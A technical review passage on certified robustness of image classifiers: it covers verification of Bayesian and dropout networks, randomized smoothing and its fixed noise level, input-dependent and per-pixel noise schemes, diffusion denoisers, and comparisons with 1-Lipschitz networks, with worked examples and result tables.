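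A layer that randomly switches a unit off shows the benefit. Let h = w·x, where w is 0 or 2 with equal probability and x lies between 0.5 and 1, and let the score gap be h − 0.3. An interval bound must include h = 0, so it shows only that the gap is at least −0.3, which certifies nothing. The functional Lagrangian bounds the expected value of the negated gap, 0.3 − h. With the multiplier λ(h) = −h, the last term is 0.3 − h + h = 0.3, and the first is at most −0.5, since w averages 1 and x is at least 0.5. The expected negated gap is therefore at most −0.2, so the expected gap is at least 0.2.

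Berrada and colleagues proved that every choice of Lagrange multiplier functions gives a valid bound, and that the best choice gives the exact answer when the objective is an expected value. The best multiplier for a layer's output is the expected final objective given that output, which is generally intractable to compute. Most of their experiments use linear multipliers, which give simple formulas for the middle layers. For the final softmax, the verifier checks 3ᵈ cases for d classes, which is 59,049 for ten classes but far too many for a hundred.

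The framework covers Bayesian networks, networks with dropout (random switching-off of units) at test time, inputs with noise from an uncertain distribution, and VAEs. For VAEs, the requirement, stated in an appendix, is that the expected reconstruction error stay below a threshold for every input in a set. This limits the average error over latent samples, whereas CIVET limits the error of a single draw. The paper's main experiments don't include a VAE, but Xu and colleagues later used the verifier to compare CIVET with Lipschitz-VAEs.

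The verifier requires every random quantity to be bounded, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each Gaussian at three standard deviations. With thousands of weights, almost every draw from the original posterior has at least one weight outside these limits. The certificate therefore applies only if the deployed model also samples from the truncated posterior.

Verification can reveal robustness that looser bounds missed, but it doesn't make a network more robust. Berrada and colleagues deliberately chose networks that had not been trained to be verifiable. In one test, a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 had to give lower confidence to CIFAR-100 images than to CIFAR-10 images, even when an attacker changed the CIFAR-100 images by up to 0.001. The score was the share of image pairs ranked correctly, so guessing would score 50%. The guaranteed score rose from 0% with earlier bounds to 29.5%,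 which is still worse than guessing. Under an actual attack, the network scored 67.4%.

Safe weight sets, by contrast, can be used to change a model. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) looks for a set of weights that keeps a controlled system safe indefinitely, and the controller then rejects any sampled weights outside that set. Batten and colleagues note that this approach works only for small networks.

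### Two guarantees for the same networks

Batten et al. and Berrada et al. both tested the six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper. The table gives, in percent, the average certified probability that a sampled network is robust and the share of images whose averaged prediction is certified.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Weights | ε | Sampled network (Batten and colleagues) | Averaged prediction (Berrada and colleagues) |
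|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 58.4 | 77.2 |
| 1 × 256 | 204,000 | 0.025 | 51.2 | 76.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 37.3 | 74.6 |
| 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 26.1 | 87.4 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 1,864,000 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 42.4 |

Because these posteriors are so narrow, sampled networks hardly differ, and the true values of the two measures should be close. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the verifiers and from truncating the posterior. At each depth, the box method certifies less as the number of weights grows. The 2020 paper reported useful certificates for networks with more than a million weights, but the corrected code produces none for the largest network. The functional Lagrangian's performance declines less with size, but the method adds more than 500 seconds of computation to the roughly 17 that linear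 bounds take.

A posterior with more variance is harder to cover. Batten and colleagues trained two networks with standard deviations of about 0.001, a hundred times larger than in the 2020 networks. They certified an average probability of 71.8% at ε = 0.01 for the network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, but only 56.4% at ε = 0.001 for the one with 150 neurons per layer. The 2021 method of Wicker and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't propagate boxes of weights. Certifying the average of N networks takes N ordinary IBP runs, however wide the posterior is, but the guarantee covers only those N networks.

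The average score gap can also be positive when some of the sampled networks are badly wrong. For example, a gap of 1 in 90% of draws and −5 in the other 10% averages 0.4. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) therefore certifies the average over only the worst part of the output distribution, such as the worst 25%. The method can also certify the full average, and on MNIST its bounds on that average were 87.3% or 93.6% tighter, depending on the settings, than those of BNN-DP, a verifier from 2023.

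## Randomized smoothing: unconstrained networks and the fixed noise level

The randomness built into VAEs and Bayesian networks makes them harder to certify, whereas randomized smoothing adds noise to an ordinary classifier's input in order to certify it. Randomized smoothing doesn't limit the classifier's layers, weights or steepness, so it works with any architecture, but the noise must have the same standard deviation σ for every input.

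### Certifying a majority vote

The method starts with any trained classifier, the base network. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of an input, many times over, and the base network labels each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier predicts the label that is most probable under this noise. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantee for such a classifier and Li and colleagues a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the best possible one. If the most probable label has a probability p above ½, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

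certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

For a neural network, p cannot be computed exactly, so the certification algorithm estimates it. The algorithm labels 100 noisy copies to find the likely most common label, then labels 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. From the count, it computes a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. It reports the corresponding radius if the bound is above ½ and abstains otherwise. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius about 0.57.

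The failure probability δ, set to 0.001 here, is the chance that an unlucky sample led the smoothing algorithm to issue a false certificate. The δ of a VAE is instead the share of draws in which the VAE can produce a bad output even when its certificate is valid.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Raising this limit to 5σ would take about 24 million copies per image.

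The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the base network, so every prediction requires a vote. A prediction needs far fewer copies than a certificate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues predicted a label from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. The prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a different winning label but not an abstention, so an attacker can raise these rates within the certified radius by bringing the top two labels close to a tie.

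### Why the base network can be arbitrarily steep

An attack moves the center of the noise by some distance d. The proof looks for the base network that suffers most from this move, among all those that give the winning label to a share p of the original noisy copies. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, supplies the answer: a network with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move. Its share of the winning label falls to

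Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a move of 0.5 reduces the share to 0.63, and a move of 0.58 reduces it to ½. Since the base network could be the flat-boundary network, p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The same formula shows that moving the input a distance d changes the score Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. With σ = 0.25, this bound is 4 for every base network. It holds even for a network with a single input x that jumps from one label to the other at zero. After smoothing, the second label has probability Φ(x/σ), so its score is x/σ, with slope exactly 1/σ. For positive x, dividing the score by this slope gives a certified radius of x, the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing therefore also uses a Lipschitz certificate, but the noise imposes the bound, so training doesn't have to.

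The base network does have to classify noisy images well. For a 224 × 224 color photograph, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97, a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images.

### What a single noise level costs

A small σ keeps images recognizable but limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is 0.95. A larger σ raises this limit but hides details that distinguish the classes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed network had 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

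In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) found that raising σ from 0.12 to 1 reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 47.2%. Most of the loss came from abstentions, which rose from 3.8% to 29%, while wrong labels rose from 14.8% to 23.8%. Abstentions increased because under heavy noise often no label had a probability provably above ½.

The loss of accuracy also varies by class. Heavy noise shrinks the region of any class that other classes surround, because many of the noisy samples land outside it. Súkeník and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues in which accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at the higher noise level.

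An image near a decision boundary needs a low noise level σ, while one far from any boundary could tolerate much more noise and be certified for a larger radius. Choosing σ separately for each input would therefore make sense.

### Why σ can't simply depend on the input

The proof compares two noise distributions that differ only in their centers. If σ depends on the input, the attacked image may get a different σ, and the comparison no longer holds.

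A one-dimensional example shows how the certificate can fail when σ depends on the input. Suppose the base network answers A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 0.25, almost every noisy copy gets the label A, and the formula gives a certified radius of about 0.96. Suppose the rule for choosing σ assigns σ = 2 to the input 0.1. Only 38% of that input's noisy copies land between −1 and 1, so the smoothed network predicts B. A perturbation of 0.1 has changed the prediction, although it is within the certified radius. Fixing the encoder variance of a VAE prevents the same problem.

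In high dimensions, even small differences in σ matter. Gaussian noise in N dimensions has a length close to σ√N, so the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the shell has a radius of about 27.7 and a thickness of about 0.35. Reducing σ by 5% moves the shell inward by 1.4, about four times its thickness. The two shells barely overlap, so a base network could give one label on the first and another on the second, even when the image itself is unperturbed.

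Súkeník and colleagues proved this formally. When the two noise levels differ, the worst-case base network has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one. If σ at the attacked input is too small a fraction of σ at the original, no certificate based on p alone can cover that pair of inputs. For p = 0.999, the fraction must be at least 0.908 on MNIST, 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. These minimums apply at zero distance, and a useful radius requires the two levels to be even closer. The permitted relative difference in σ between two typical test images shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

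Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid method within these limits. It sets σ from the average distance between an input and its 20 nearest training images, and lets σ change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. The certificate assumes the worst σ that this rate allows. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified some larger radii than a constant σ of 0.12 or 0.25, but it generally did worse at σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy and the differences between classes hardly changed. Numerical problems kept them from applying the method to ImageNet.

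Several earlier papers searched for the best σ for each test image, and Súkeník and colleagues showed that the resulting certificates were invalid. Other papers divided the input space into regions with one σ each, which is valid. However, those methods create and store the regions as test images arrive, so the result for one image can depend on which images came before it.

### Dual Randomized Smoothing

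*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ vary widely between images but requires it to be constant around each one. The paper proves that if σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of an input, and standard smoothing with that value certifies a radius R_c, then the prediction is stable within the smaller of the two radii.

Every attacked input closer than R_σ to the original gets the same σ, so in that region the classifier is identical to one with a fixed σ, and the standard certificate applies. Values of σ further away don't affect the certificate. Sun and colleagues attribute their greater flexibility to a proof based on Lipschitz continuity instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. But the argument above works with either proof, so the flexibility comes from requiring σ to be locally constant. The limits found by Súkeník and colleagues don't apply because the original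 and attacked inputs have the same noise level.

The remaining step is to prove that σ is constant near a given image. Sun and colleagues train a second network, the variance estimator, to choose σ from a few values, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They then smooth the estimator as well, and its certificate shows that no perturbation within R_σ changes the chosen value.

For example, suppose the estimator picks σ = 0.5 with probability 0.75 under its own noise of standard deviation 1. Then R_σ is 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.67. If the classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.98, R_c is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.98) = 1.03. The final radius is the smaller of the two, 0.67, so the classifier's extra certainty doesn't increase it.

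Either certificate can fail, so Sun and colleagues allow each a failure probability of 0.0005, which keeps the total at 0.001. The stricter confidence level barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 copies, 99% agreement and σ = 1. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The method still has a fixed noise level, because the estimator itself uses one global σ. This σ has to be at least as large as the largest candidate noise level, or the estimator's own cap would limit the final radius. The estimator therefore always works with very noisy images, but it only has to choose among a few noise levels rather than all the classes.

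### Training the estimator

Sun and colleagues create training labels by certifying each training image at every candidate σ and recording the radii. They use only 100 noisy copies for this because more copies barely improved the results.

A wrong choice of σ can reduce the certified radius slightly or to zero. If the three candidates give radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, any of them will do, but if they give 0, 1.6 and 0, only the second is usable. The training target therefore weights each candidate in proportion to the exponential of its radius, which gives 32%, 36% and 32% in the first case and 14%, 71% and 14% in the second. An additional loss term rewards the estimator for making the same choice on different noisy copies of an image, which enlarges R_σ. After the estimator is trained, the classifier is fine-tuned on images with the noise levels that the estimator selects.

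On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 22.58 seconds, about 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. ImageNet required much more computation, as creating the labels alone took 42 hours on 128 processors.

### Whether adapting the noise pays off

The next table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images certified at each radius, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The radius 0 column gives clean accuracy. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels in turn and uses the largest one that yields a certificate.

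| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One σ, 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One σ, 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 | 0 |
| One σ, 1 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 | 2.15 |
| Dual, original classifier | 68.34 | 41.28 | 29.01 | 12.73 | 4.73 | 1.83 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 | 2.34 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 | 3.14 |

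The fine-tuned Dual classifier beats the single σ of 1 at every radius and Multiscale at every radius except 0. It is 2 to 4 points worse than the single σ of 0.5 up to radius 1.25, but it still certifies some images beyond 1.6, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. The three single-σ classifiers had no fine-tuning. When all methods use the same original classifier, at least one single σ beats Dual smoothing at each radius in the table.

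On ImageNet, the fine-tuned Dual classifier beats both Multiscale and the single σ of 1 at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but it falls behind both at radius 2:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One σ, 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| One σ, 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, original classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
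| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

A user who cares about only one radius should therefore choose a single σ to suit it. Dual smoothing helps when one classifier has to serve a wide range of radii. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy is at most 4.4 points lower than with σ = 0.5 at radii up to 1.5, and in return it certifies 17% of images at radius 2.

The losses show that the estimator is far from ideal, because one that always found the best σ, with a large enough R_σ, would match or beat every single-σ classifier at every radius. Adding 0.75 as a fourth candidate on CIFAR-10 lowered certified accuracy at all radii, probably because the choice became harder to make and to certify. Narrowing the candidates to 0.25 and 0.5 worked better. Even without fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 78.37%, almost 5 points above the classifier with a single σ of 0.5, and certified accuracy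 was at most 2.7 points below that classifier's at radii up to 1.25.

Sun and colleagues also use the estimator to choose among separate classifiers, each trained for one noise level. The theorem allows this because the choice of classifier, like the choice of σ, is constant within R_σ.

### Different noise for different pixels

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) also varies the noise within an image, giving each pixel its own noise level. Its theorem follows from dividing each pixel's value by that pixel's noise multiplier, which makes the noise uniform again, so the usual certificate applies in the rescaled units. In the original units, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further along the noisier pixels.

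If two pixels have multipliers 1 and 3 and the uniform certificate has radius 0.58, the certified region is an ellipse that extends 0.58 in one direction and 1.74 in the other. An attacker can choose the weaker direction, so the certified ℓ2 radius is still 0.58. Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the region's volume, here √(0.58 × 1.74) ≈ 1.00, which they acknowledge isn't a formal guarantee. They report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier methods at large radii, but a gain in the volume measure doesn't necessarily mean a gain against the worst perturbation of a given length.

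The simplest version uses a fixed pattern, with less noise at the center of the image, where the important content usually is. A second version learns one pattern for the whole dataset. Neither pattern depends on the input, so both versions are sound. The third version uses a small network to generate a pattern for each image, which raises the problem of input-dependent noise again.

Hong and colleagues object that if a method computes the noise from whatever input it receives, an attacked image gets different noise from the clean one. The certificate for the clean image then no longer applies to the classifier used on the attacked image. They instead compute the noise from the clean image only and keep it for all perturbed versions, and their theorem is correct under that definition.

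The remedy doesn't work for a deployed classifier, however. A system under attack receives only the altered image, so it can't compute the noise from the clean one. The paper's own prediction algorithm generates the noise from the image it is given. In the one-dimensional example, a system that receives 0.1 would have to know that the original input was 0 to use σ = 0.25. The per-image certificate is therefore meaningful only if someone records the noise pattern before an attacker can alter the image.

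Dual smoothing answers the objection within its certified radius. The system computes σ from the attacked image, but the estimator's certificate guarantees the same σ as for the clean image. This guarantee holds for the ideal vote over all possible noise. With a limited number of noisy copies, an attacker could still push the estimator's vote toward a tie and cause an abstention, and Dual smoothing gives the attacker two votes to target.

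### Pretrained denoisers

The certificate doesn't depend on the base network's form, so any change that makes the network label noisy images more accurately makes the certificates larger. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and treating the pair as the base network. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser, since such models already remove the kind of noise that smoothing adds.

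They certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without retraining either network. That was 14 points above the best earlier result of any kind; Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%.

Sun and colleagues built all the classifiers in their tables this way. For ImageNet, they combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier. Their results therefore show what adaptive noise adds to an already strong denoiser.

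*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses a class-conditional diffusion model, which generates images of a requested class, as the classifier. The model classifies an image by testing which class label best explains it. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, smoothing such a model gave better certified accuracy than earlier methods, with or without special training. The evaluation used only 1,000 noisy copies per image, which at δ = 0.001 would cap the radius at about 2.5σ. The result doesn't carry over directly to full-size photographs, because no suitable class-conditional diffusion model was available at 256 × 256 pixels.

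### Comparison with deterministic certificates

The most direct comparison with 1-Lipschitz networks is on ImageNet at radius 1. For all three classifiers below, the radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm and accuracies are in percent.

| Classifier | Guarantee | Noisy copies per certificate | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | deterministic | none | 41.0 | 22.4 |
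| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | probabilistic | 100,000 | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothed diffusion denoiser and classifier, σ = 0.5 | probabilistic | 10,000 | 74.4 | 52.4 |

The smoothed ResNet-50 dates from 2019 and has about an eightieth of LipNeXt's parameters, yet it certifies almost 15 points more. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 500 images, so the standard error is about 2 points, far too small to explain the difference. Smoothing also leads at small radii. Any image certified at radius 0.5 is also certified at 36/255, so the denoised classifier certifies at least 64.4% there, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%.

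On CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz networks now perform about as well as randomized smoothing. At radius 108/255 (0.42), the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8%, compared with at least 57.0% for smoothing with σ = 0.25. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 6 points higher than smoothing's. So the disadvantage of 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet is not a general property of deterministic certificates.

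Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high and lowering the rate requires many more noisy copies. The second claim is too strong. With 100,000 copies and 99% agreement, lowering the rate δ from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius by less than 1%, so a user who can accept any nonzero δ can have a very small one. LipNeXt's guarantee is also conditional because it assumes exact arithmetic.

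Computation is the more serious difference. LipNeXt's certificate takes a single run of the network, while smoothing takes thousands, and Brau and colleagues count this computation among the main obstacles to using smoothing in practice. It also limits research evaluations, most of which cover at most 1,000 images, according to Hu and colleagues.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise is much weaker against ℓ∞ perturbations. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and the best classifier in Sun and colleagues' comparison certifies only 8.8% of images at ℓ2 radius 1.75. A much smaller interval-trained network certifies about 35% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. At 2/255, the ℓ2 length is 0.43, and smoothing certifies at least 57.0%, compared with 64.4% for the best interval-trained network in *CTBENCH*. The conversion is conservative because the ℓ2 ball also contains many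 perturbations that the ℓ∞ limit excludes. But Cohen and colleagues proved that a Gaussian vote can't certify any region that extends beyond this ball from the base network's label probabilities alone.
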